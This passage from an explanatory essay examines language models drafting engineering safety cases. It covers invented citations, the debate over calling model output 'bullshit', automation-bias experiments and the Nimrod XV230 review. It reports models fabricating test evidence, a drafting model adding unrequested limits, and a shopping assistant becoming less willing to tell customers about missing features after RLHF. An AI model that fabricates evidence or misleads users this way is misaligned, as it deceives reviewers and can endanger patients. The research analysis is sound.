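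Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably reduce unsupported arguments. In the same study, doing so raised empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5% in GPT-4o-mini. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in two other models.

### The dispute over calling it "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. He wrote that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that the term fits language models better than "hallucination" does, and applies it to all of the models' activity, not just their false statements. The paper also separates "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience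 about what the speaker is trying to do.

Graydon and Lehman brought this argument into safety engineering, largely because they think engineers will be suitably sceptical of a model they regard as a bullshitter. They also expect models to reproduce patterns without identifying where the underlying principles apply, and so to handle unusual cases poorly and repeat faults from their training data. In *LLMs Are BS*, a talk for a general audience, Lehman warned that models blend true and false statements seamlessly.

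The description fits a hollow argument well. The citation of LT-114 is false, but the bigger problem is that the model would have written it whether or not anyone had tested the lockout. If the company happened to have a report with that number, the citation would be correct by luck, and an engineer would still have no reason to trust the next one.

There are good objections to the label "bullshit", however. Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person with aims, who pretends to inform people while trying to influence them. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu hold that a language model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define its bullshit by what its designers intended. Liang and colleagues reply that it is enough to look at the outcomes a model favours and how it represents the facts internally.

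Researchers can also measure indifference to truth, and models have it to different degrees. Liang's group computes a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between a model's internal beliefs and its explicit claims. A score near 1 means the claims have little to do with the beliefs. A score near 0 means the claims either follow the beliefs closely or systematically contradict them, as a liar's would. RLHF made the model more indifferent, raising the index by 0.285. Hicks and his co-authors miss this difference when they call everything language models write bullshit. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models can estimate reasonably well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct.

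People also rarely agree on what counts as bullshit. When Liang's group asked people to label examples, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The group used another model as the judge for its main results. Its labels matched the majority's 70% to 90% of the time, and every time on examples where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

The dispute matters to a reviewer mainly because it affects whether to use a model's confidence as a guide. If a model produces text without regard to truth, its confidence is no guide and every line needs the same scrutiny. If it makes ordinary errors, as Kalai and colleagues think, a reviewer could start with the lines where its confidence is lowest. But even a well-calibrated model cannot determine from its training data whether a manufacturer has a report on file. "Bullshit" is therefore more useful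 as a warning to readers than as an explanation. The explanation based on training and scoring has the advantage of suggesting what developers could change.

### What tests on safety cases have measured

The NASA survey by Graydon and Lehman found that 12 of the 14 works it reviewed gave better performance as a reason for using language models, but only eight tested performance, using three kinds of test. The literature was also young, consisting of four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper.

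Knowledge checks test whether a model knows the notation for safety arguments. One group used 13 factual questions and six requests for small examples, such as a goal with two sub-goals. A good score does not show that the model can reason about a real system like an aircraft or a pump.

**Replication checks** compare a model's output with something people wrote earlier. In one check, a model looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt, for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Human assessors judged that it fully identified more than half of the defeaters in the original, although the model may have seen the original in training. The method also doesn't count good doubts that the human writers missed. Other researchers complained that a model did not produce the right number of defeaters, but Graydon and Lehman question what the right number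 would be.

**Comparative studies** measure several models or prompts against the same human baseline. They can help an engineer choose a prompt, but if the baseline is poor, the best score only shows which model or prompt matched it most closely.

Graydon and Lehman also object to the comparison with unaided people. If a model helps because it has learned common defeaters, a printed checklist of those defeaters might help engineers just as much, so a fair trial would also test a checklist.

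The studies from York University in Toronto mostly measure similarity. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) used two models to fill in templates taken from existing safety cases. Two of the researchers rated 40 of the results for "reasonability", meaning that a case is useful and coherent and contains valid elements that the human authors had not thought of. The errors they describe are mainly structural. Reasonability is a better measure of quality than a count of matching words, but the raters had helped develop the method, and a case can seem reasonable even if the tests it cites never took place.

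Odu and colleagues ran each prompt for Baidu Apollo five times. GPT-4o scored 0.386 with the full prompt and 0.014 with the short one on exact matches with the human version, a stricter measure than similarity in meaning. However, the full prompt included material that the researchers had produced while writing the human version, so the improvement partly reflects the model's ability to reassemble what they had already worked out. A company may want exactly that from a drafting tool, but its engineers still have to do the analysis. Neither York study's scores can be converted into a rate of fabricated evidence.

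The best available figure on missing support comes from a security study, *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that searches a company's documents and writes assurance cases for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They tried it on a wildfire monitoring product, instructing the model to base its claims on evidence and to be explicit about gaps.

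The system wrote 70 assurance cases containing 356 items of evidence, 49 of which (13.8%) did not point to a source. The researchers treat these 49 as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation. Some may be, but the model could equally have made them up, and there is no way to tell from the count. The other 307 may not be sound either, because the researchers checked whether each had a link, not whether the linked document supported the claim. Those 307 links led to only 42 distinct source entries, of which 22 had a recognisable file extension.

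Errors of form are much easier to fix than errors of content. In this design, standard software automatically repairs output that breaks the required structure, but no comparable software can repair an item of evidence that refers to nothing.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) collects human-written and model-written cases and trains software to tell them apart. This could help a regulator who wants to know how a company produced a case, but it would not settle whether the evidence exists, because people and models can both cite real or nonexistent tests. Models also overlook evidence that exists, as one did in Yu and colleagues' trial when it reported that a claim about a pump had none.

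### Errors in other technical writing

Outside safety cases, researchers have looked more closely at the content of model-written engineering documents. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) took an expert's description of what an unmanned military ground vehicle should be able to do and divided it into 52 writing tasks. They gave these to three models, using three styles of prompt. Text-comparison software could not distinguish the expert's description from the best version that a model wrote from the most detailed prompts.

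The researchers then read that version closely. The expert had limited the price of one vehicle to $0.60 million, but the model, a version of Claude, wrote $383 million, more than a fighter jet costs. For the total cost of owning the fleet, the expert had $3.5 billion and the model had $25 million. By the model's figures, the whole fleet would cost about a fifteenth as much as one vehicle. Yet both of the model's entries had the expected format, with a threshold, an objective, a financial year and a short rationale. Topcu's group thought this professional appearance was particularly misleading.

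They found two other recurring faults. The model added features and limits that nobody had asked for, and it turned broad needs into precise requirements too early. For example, it specified operation from −20 to +60 degrees Celsius without citing a standard or an analysis. On 35 questions of this kind, more than half of its answers contained such premature requirements. An unsupported temperature range is harder to catch than a $383 million vehicle, because the range might well be right.

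Topcu's group chose the most expert-like version for this reading, so they did not measure an average error rate. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and a current model might notice that the two costs contradict each other, but it still could not know the right price without a cost analysis.

Invented references have been easier to count. Walters and Wilder, in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), had two versions of ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 citations. The cited work did not exist in 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Both versions wrote from memory, so these figures are a poor guide to a 2026 model that can search the web or a company's files.

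Such references also appear in paid professional work. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000. The report, titled as an assurance review, examined a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients. It contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent academic works. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. One of the invented books was attributed to a law professor whose work he knew. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

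This incident shows that invented sources can get past both a large consultancy and its client, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The person who found them knew the field and looked at the references. Few outsiders could check a safety case this way, because most of its sources are internal reports.

### Which errors have become rarer?

Models have improved most where the answer follows from a pattern or from material they are given. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the right answer, which is one. Longer reasoning should also help with faults that are visible inside a safety case, such as a hazard in the log that no branch covers, or two costs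 that cannot both be true.

References to published work have probably become more reliable too. The fall from 55% to 18% came from one change of model, before web search was common, and a model that can search can check a title before citing it. Reasoning and search do not help in the same way when a fact is missing from every file the model can open. The model then has to report that the fact is missing, and whether it does depends more on its training.

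A model can also overstate facts it has, for example by turning "within four seconds" into "immediately". Liang and colleagues measured how closely their shopping assistant's claims followed its data, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). The score fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF. When the data showed that a product lacked a feature, the assistant told the customer so 61.9% of the time before RLHF and 25.8% afterwards.

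That experiment compared small models before and after one kind of training, so it cannot show whether unreported gaps and overstated results have become rarer in newer models. Researchers could find out by giving several generations of models the same pump files with the lockout report missing.

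## Do reviewers trust a case because it is well presented or machine-made?

Suppose a reviewer accepts the flawed pump case, including its citation of the nonexistent lockout report LT-114. Leaving aside any wish to see the pump approved, there are two likely reasons. The reviewer may have found the case persuasive because it is clear, orderly and confidently worded, and would then have accepted it just as readily with an engineer's name on it. Or the reviewer may have known that a language model wrote it and assumed that the software had got the facts right.

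An experimenter could separate these effects by writing a well-written and a clumsy version of the case, with the same faults in both, and presenting each version under an engineer's name and under a language model's. If reviewers accepted the well-written version more often under either name, they would be responding to polish. If they accepted the case more often under the model's name, however clumsy the writing, they would be deferring to a machine. Most existing experiments test only one effect or measure both together, so the interpretation of each depends on which effect it could have detected.

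### Ease of reading and judged truth

In his 2025 slides, Bloomfield asks twice why he preferred the "worse" safety report, but doesn't answer. He also calls AI "articulate and persuasive, beguiling", and lists reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks of having models look for defeaters. His preference is only an anecdote, but he co-wrote the definition of a safety case that many engineers use, so he knew what a good one should contain.

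Part of the answer may be processing fluency, the psychological term for how easily a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were either easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy ones significantly more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

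Most participants presumably didn't know where Osorno is, so they had little else to judge by. A reviewer who knows a lot about infusion pumps may be in the same position with LT-114, because they can't work out from engineering knowledge whether a company has a particular report on file.

Expertise does help reviewers recognize some kinds of empty content. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. He had given one abstract an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. People tended to rate that abstract more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. Engineers may therefore not be swayed by meaningless equations in a safety case, but this won't help them with LT-114.

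### Explanations that make wrong answers more acceptable

A safety case is a long explanation of why a system is safe, so experiments on explanations are closer to reviewing one than experiments on coloured text are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school entrance test. They received advice, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

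The same thing can happen in medicine. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, giving doctors a visual or written explanation of a machine's decision does not reliably protect them from its mistakes, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that earlier studies of language models mostly tested whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influenced doctors.

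However, the background section of *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, anyone can check a written-out route through a maze by following it with a finger to see whether it hits a wall.

A safety case contains steps of both kinds. A clear layout helps reviewers notice a hazard that the argument doesn't cover, but a good explanation of a test's results doesn't help them check whether the test took place. A well-presented case could therefore make reviewers better at judging validity and worse at judging soundness.

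The best evidence that polish alone can mislead people reading model-written text is the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, in which people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on human approval. Models wrote the answers both before and after the training, so deference to a machine cannot explain the increase, and the trained model's wrong answers must have been more convincing.

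In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues studied how people rate such text when nobody points out its flaws. They collected 240 model responses to prompts about decisions at sea, such as whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage it. Raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Plausibility, support for understanding and ease of acting on the response each averaged between 3.4 and 4.2. Grounding, meaning whether the response made its assumptions, sources or reasoning clear, averaged only 2.43.

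The raters found many responses plausible and usable although they could not see what the responses were based on. They agreed little about plausibility and even less about grounding, with scores of 0.22 and 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study did not compare the responses with text written by people, so the ratings don't show that polish caused the high scores.

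### When polish stops being a good sign

Trusting a well-presented case used to be reasonable. Writing one took time and some understanding of the system, and a company that took care over its documents had probably taken care over its tests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how good presentation can lose most of its value as a sign of careful work. The numbers below are illustrative.

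Suppose that 70% of the cases a reviewer receives are sound. Polish appears in 90% of the sound cases and 30% of the unsound ones. After seeing that a case is polished, the reviewer should calculate:

P(sound given polished) = (0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.63 / 0.72 ≈ 0.88

Now suppose that everyone drafts with language models, and polish appears in 95% of sound cases and 90% of unsound ones. The same calculation gives 0.665 / 0.935, or about 0.71. Seeing the polish has raised the probability by only one percentage point. It is easier to see why by counting 1,000 cases:

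| | Before language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 630 | 665 |
| Unsound and polished | 90 | 270 |
| Sound and unpolished | 70 | 35 |
| Unsound and unpolished | 210 | 30 |
| Share of polished cases that are sound | 88% | 71% |

A reviewer who keeps the old habit expects about one polished case in eight to be unsound, but nearly three in ten are. Clumsy presentation has also become a less useful warning, since only 30 of the 300 unsound cases now have it, down from 210.

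The strength of polish as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in sound cases than in unsound ones. In the example, this ratio falls from 3 to about 1.06, so reviewers should give polish almost no weight. They still have no reason to prefer bad writing, because polish remains very slight evidence that a case is sound, and a clear case is easier to check.

The change would probably be gradual. If models drafted half of the cases and the reviewer could not tell which half, a polished case would have about a 78% chance of being sound. The example also assumes that 70% of cases are sound, but models might change that too. If easier drafting encouraged companies to submit weaker cases and only 60% were sound, a polished case would have a 61% chance of being sound, below the 70% the reviewer started with in the original example.

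People can correct a habit like this if they find out when they are wrong. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a reviewer who approves an unsound pump case may never find out, because most pumps with an untested lockout will not kill anyone. Even if there is an accident, it might come years later. The old habit could therefore last a long time.

This problem differs from the one in the Osorno experiment, where the colour of a statement was never a sign of its truth and giving it any weight was always a mistake. Polish used to be some evidence that a safety case was sound, so a reviewer who relies on it could be rational and still be overconfident, because language models can now write polished arguments that lack support.

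### Deferring to a machine

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. An *error of commission* is following a machine's incorrect advice, as when a reviewer accepts LT-114 because a model cited it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when the model never mentions the patient's button and the reviewer doesn't notice that the case ignores it.

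The founding experiments on automation bias came from aviation research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

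The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another 6. The researchers told students with the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and map were always correct. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

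The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events the aid missed, but across all 100 events the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which errors matter most. In a safety case, a model could help a reviewer with dozens of routine hazards and still do harm overall if it led the reviewer to miss one that kills a patient.

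The monitoring aid gave only brief announcements and instructions, so it is very unlikely that the students followed it because it was well written. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told they must verify every instruction, and some also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error. Learning about the bias reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but did not reduce errors of omission. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a difference.

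The last result is a concern for safety cases, which go through an internal review and then an independent assessment. Both students in each pair saw the same aid, and two reviewers who read the same model-written draft may both fail to notice that it omits a hazard. The comparison is inexact because the second student also had multiplication problems to do, but an assessor with hundreds of supporting documents also has to divide their attention.

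In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's second experiment suggests that training can still reduce the bias without eliminating it. Training cut errors of commission by about a third, a worthwhile reduction, but the students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

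### Errors without trust

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that laziness or too much trust in the machine is too simple an explanation for these mistakes. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Earlier studies had found that on average the software helped the people reading the images or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some images and increased other errors. The harmful effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

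They suggest three ways in which this could happen, and each has a counterpart in safety review:

- Readers may search less thoroughly. A reviewer might work through the hazards in a model's list and run out of time before looking for others.
- Readers may treat the absence of a mark as evidence that an area is healthy. A reviewer might drop a concern about battery changes because the model's list does not include it.
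- Readers may demand stronger signs before raising an alarm that the software has not raised. A reviewer with a mild worry about the lockout might decide to wait and see whether the model flags it.

False alarms can also cause misses, because readers have to spend time on every mark. Language models tend to produce generic and duplicate hazards when they work from prompts alone. Even a reviewer who distrusts the model completely may have little attention left to notice a missing hazard after carefully checking 40 irrelevant ones.

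### Professionals who received wrong advice

Unlike students in a simulator, radiologists have a lot at stake and professional knowledge to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

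| Experience of the reader | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, with no persuasive text, so the radiologists were again deferring to what they believed was a machine. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may matter for safety cases too. A reviewer who opens the first few references and finds them accurate could easily relax before reaching LT-114.

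Researchers have since run similar trials with language models. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

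Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

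The average covers all six cases, although only three had errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the flawed cases must have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so some never saw its advice. The comparison group also received good advice instead of none, so part of the gap may be help that the group given flawed advice didn't get, rather than harm from following errors. A third group without the model would have shown how large each part was.

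The trial also can't separate the effect of fluent writing from that of deference to a machine, because the physicians knew the advice came from ChatGPT and it was in ChatGPT's usual fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

A larger trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that the others gave the bad advice too much weight. Both groups received the flawed advice, so the trial doesn't measure how much harm it did.

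Better models will not necessarily make people better at catching the remaining errors, since users have more reason to stop checking a model that is nearly always right. In these trials the researchers planted the mistakes, so the results depend on how the physicians reacted and not on how often the model errs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. In a safety review, accepting an item of evidence takes no effort, but rejecting it can mean writing to the manufacturer, waiting for a reply and explaining the delay.

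The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They gave their own estimate first and then saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

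This figure is not comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI's advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. The order of events probably mattered too, since asking people to decide before they see a machine's answer is known to reduce over-reliance. But the reviewer of a safety case normally starts by reading the author's conclusion, the top goal in the diagram.

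### People who discount machine advice

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

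Losing trust after one error would be a sensible reaction to a fabricated citation in a safety case. A forecasting algorithm that errs once may still be the best forecaster available, but an invented test report suggests that the author, whether a person or a model, filled in evidence without checking that it existed. The reviewer then has good reason to doubt every other citation from the same source.

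Professionals may be more sceptical of algorithmic advice than the public is. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters, including some who worked in national security, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

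*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also supports this conclusion. People from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public did identification tasks with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the West Point participants' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's. West Point selects and trains its people in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference between the groups was responsible.

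Doctors also sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

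The physicians who had the model must therefore have missed or rejected a lot of good advice. Some may have distrusted it, while others may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. A safety reviewer would make a similar mistake by dismissing a correct warning about the pump because it came from a machine.

In ordinary clinical work, doctors may not copy a model's assessments at all. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that supports patients' referrals to specialists. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but nobody planted errors in PreA's output, so the trial does not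 show whether the doctors would have caught them.

The mixed results may partly reflect who takes part in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing by being wrong. All four studies that did not find the bias had experts doing work that fitted their profession, and the other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

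This is the best argument for expecting safety assessors to do well, since they are experts with a professional duty to find faults. It can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists and Qazi's physicians were also doing familiar work, though both groups knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. Experts probably resist bad advice better than online workers do, but how much better varies a great deal between tasks.

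### Would safety assessors react in the same way?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment in which safety assessors read model-written cases with known faults, though a company or regulator may have run one privately. Among the nearest published studies, one by Yu and colleagues tested language models rather than people as reviewers.

The gap is part of a larger one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety, with or without AI. They say this is because few real cases are public, companies cannot share their data, control studies are lacking, and the research is slow, laborious and short of funding. Language models make the shortage of public cases less of an obstacle, because researchers can now easily produce realistic cases with known faults. Bloomfield suggests using AI-generated examples alongside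 real ones to evaluate automation.

Until someone runs the experiment, the answer has to come from other fields, and none of them is a perfect match.

The aviation experiments differ most from safety review in their pace. Participants had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while doing several other tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. An assessor has weeks, but has to ask for the pump's event log, whereas the participants always had the correct information on screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, so the extra time may not make up for the difficulty of checking.

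Medical trials are a closer match. Most randomised ones have used written cases rather than live consultations, which *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* treats as a limitation. For safety review this is an advantage, because assessors also read documents and weigh the evidence for and against a conclusion. However, physicians in these trials could form their own diagnosis from the facts on the page, whereas an assessor can't catch an invented test report that way.

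The assessor's role should reduce automation bias. Physicians in the trials were looking for a diagnosis and could treat the model as a colleague, whereas an independent assessor's job is to look for weaknesses in someone else's argument. An assessor who has to sign the approval also has a strong reason to check the argument, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

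A reader with a motive to find faults and an easy way to check can catch invented evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers wanted the argument to fail, and because court decisions are public, they could look for the cited ones. They could not find them. An assessor reviewing a pump manufacturer's safety case usually lacks an opponent's interest in proving it wrong, and the manufacturer's test reports are private.

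Safety assessors would probably accept some faults in a model-written case that they would otherwise catch, particularly missing hazards and evidence that is slow to check. The effect appears in students, radiologists and physicians, with aids ranging from a one-line instruction to fluent prose. Its size in safety review is unknown, and neither Dratsch's 37-point drop among very experienced readers nor the pathologists' 7% is a reasonable estimate. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently. A company assumes that they will if it lets a model draft its safety case and relies on the assessor to catch the errors.

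## Does the wish to show that a system is safe make hollow arguments easier to accept?

People who write and review safety cases often hope for a particular answer, unlike the students, radiologists and physicians in the automation bias experiments, who had no particular reason to hope that the machine was right. The manufacturer wants to sell the pump, the hospital is waiting for it, and the engineers believe in what they built. Confirmation bias can therefore affect both the author and the reviewer, even if both are honest.

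Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, demonstrates the bias with a number puzzle, which he described in the Embedded.fm podcast episode *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*. He shows people the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to work out the rule behind it by suggesting further numbers. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before. People try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. Some groups get past 40 before somebody suggests 137, just to be awkward, and learns that it fits too.

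All the earlier guesses were correct, but none of them could have exposed the mistake. Evidence for a pump's safety can have the same weakness. If the testers pressed the patient's button 500 times without ever changing the battery, another 500 presses would also go well without revealing the early doses that nurses saw after battery changes.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

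The Ministry of Defence paid the Nimrod's original manufacturers to write a safety case for the aircraft. According to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks were not closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression, although fuel ran close to pipes that were at about 400 degrees. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Those responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

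The review found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety consultancy Risktec says in *The folly of 'paper safety'* that writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise.

Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. According to Risktec, the accident depended on three design flaws, dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989. When the manufacturers finished the safety case in 2005, the aircraft had therefore flown with all three flaws for only about 16 years. The rest of its record came from a different configuration, just as the pump's dose-limit tests came from a different version of its software, 3.8. The aircraft were also ageing, and the air force had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s. Fuel had also leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s without causing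 alarm.

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of to examine why it might not be. Their conclusions tended to be the ones the customer or designer wanted, and auditors tended to check the process and not the substance. He also warned that GSN can encourage self-fulfilling arguments, because the author starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

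It is hard to know how much confirmation bias contributed to this failure. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism, and the ministry was undergoing budget cuts and a major reorganisation. An investigator who starts from a crash will also find ignored warnings more easily than one who studies an aircraft that never crashed. But Haddon-Cave concluded, in a passage quoted by Hawkins, that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

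The Nimrod case shows that a belief in safety can survive four years of formal safety work, but not that the safety case created the belief, because people already thought the aircraft was safe before anyone started writing it.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases themselves encourage the bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. An author who has to make this argument will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. In a passage quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, she proposes that certification should instead consist of trying to show the system is unsafe.

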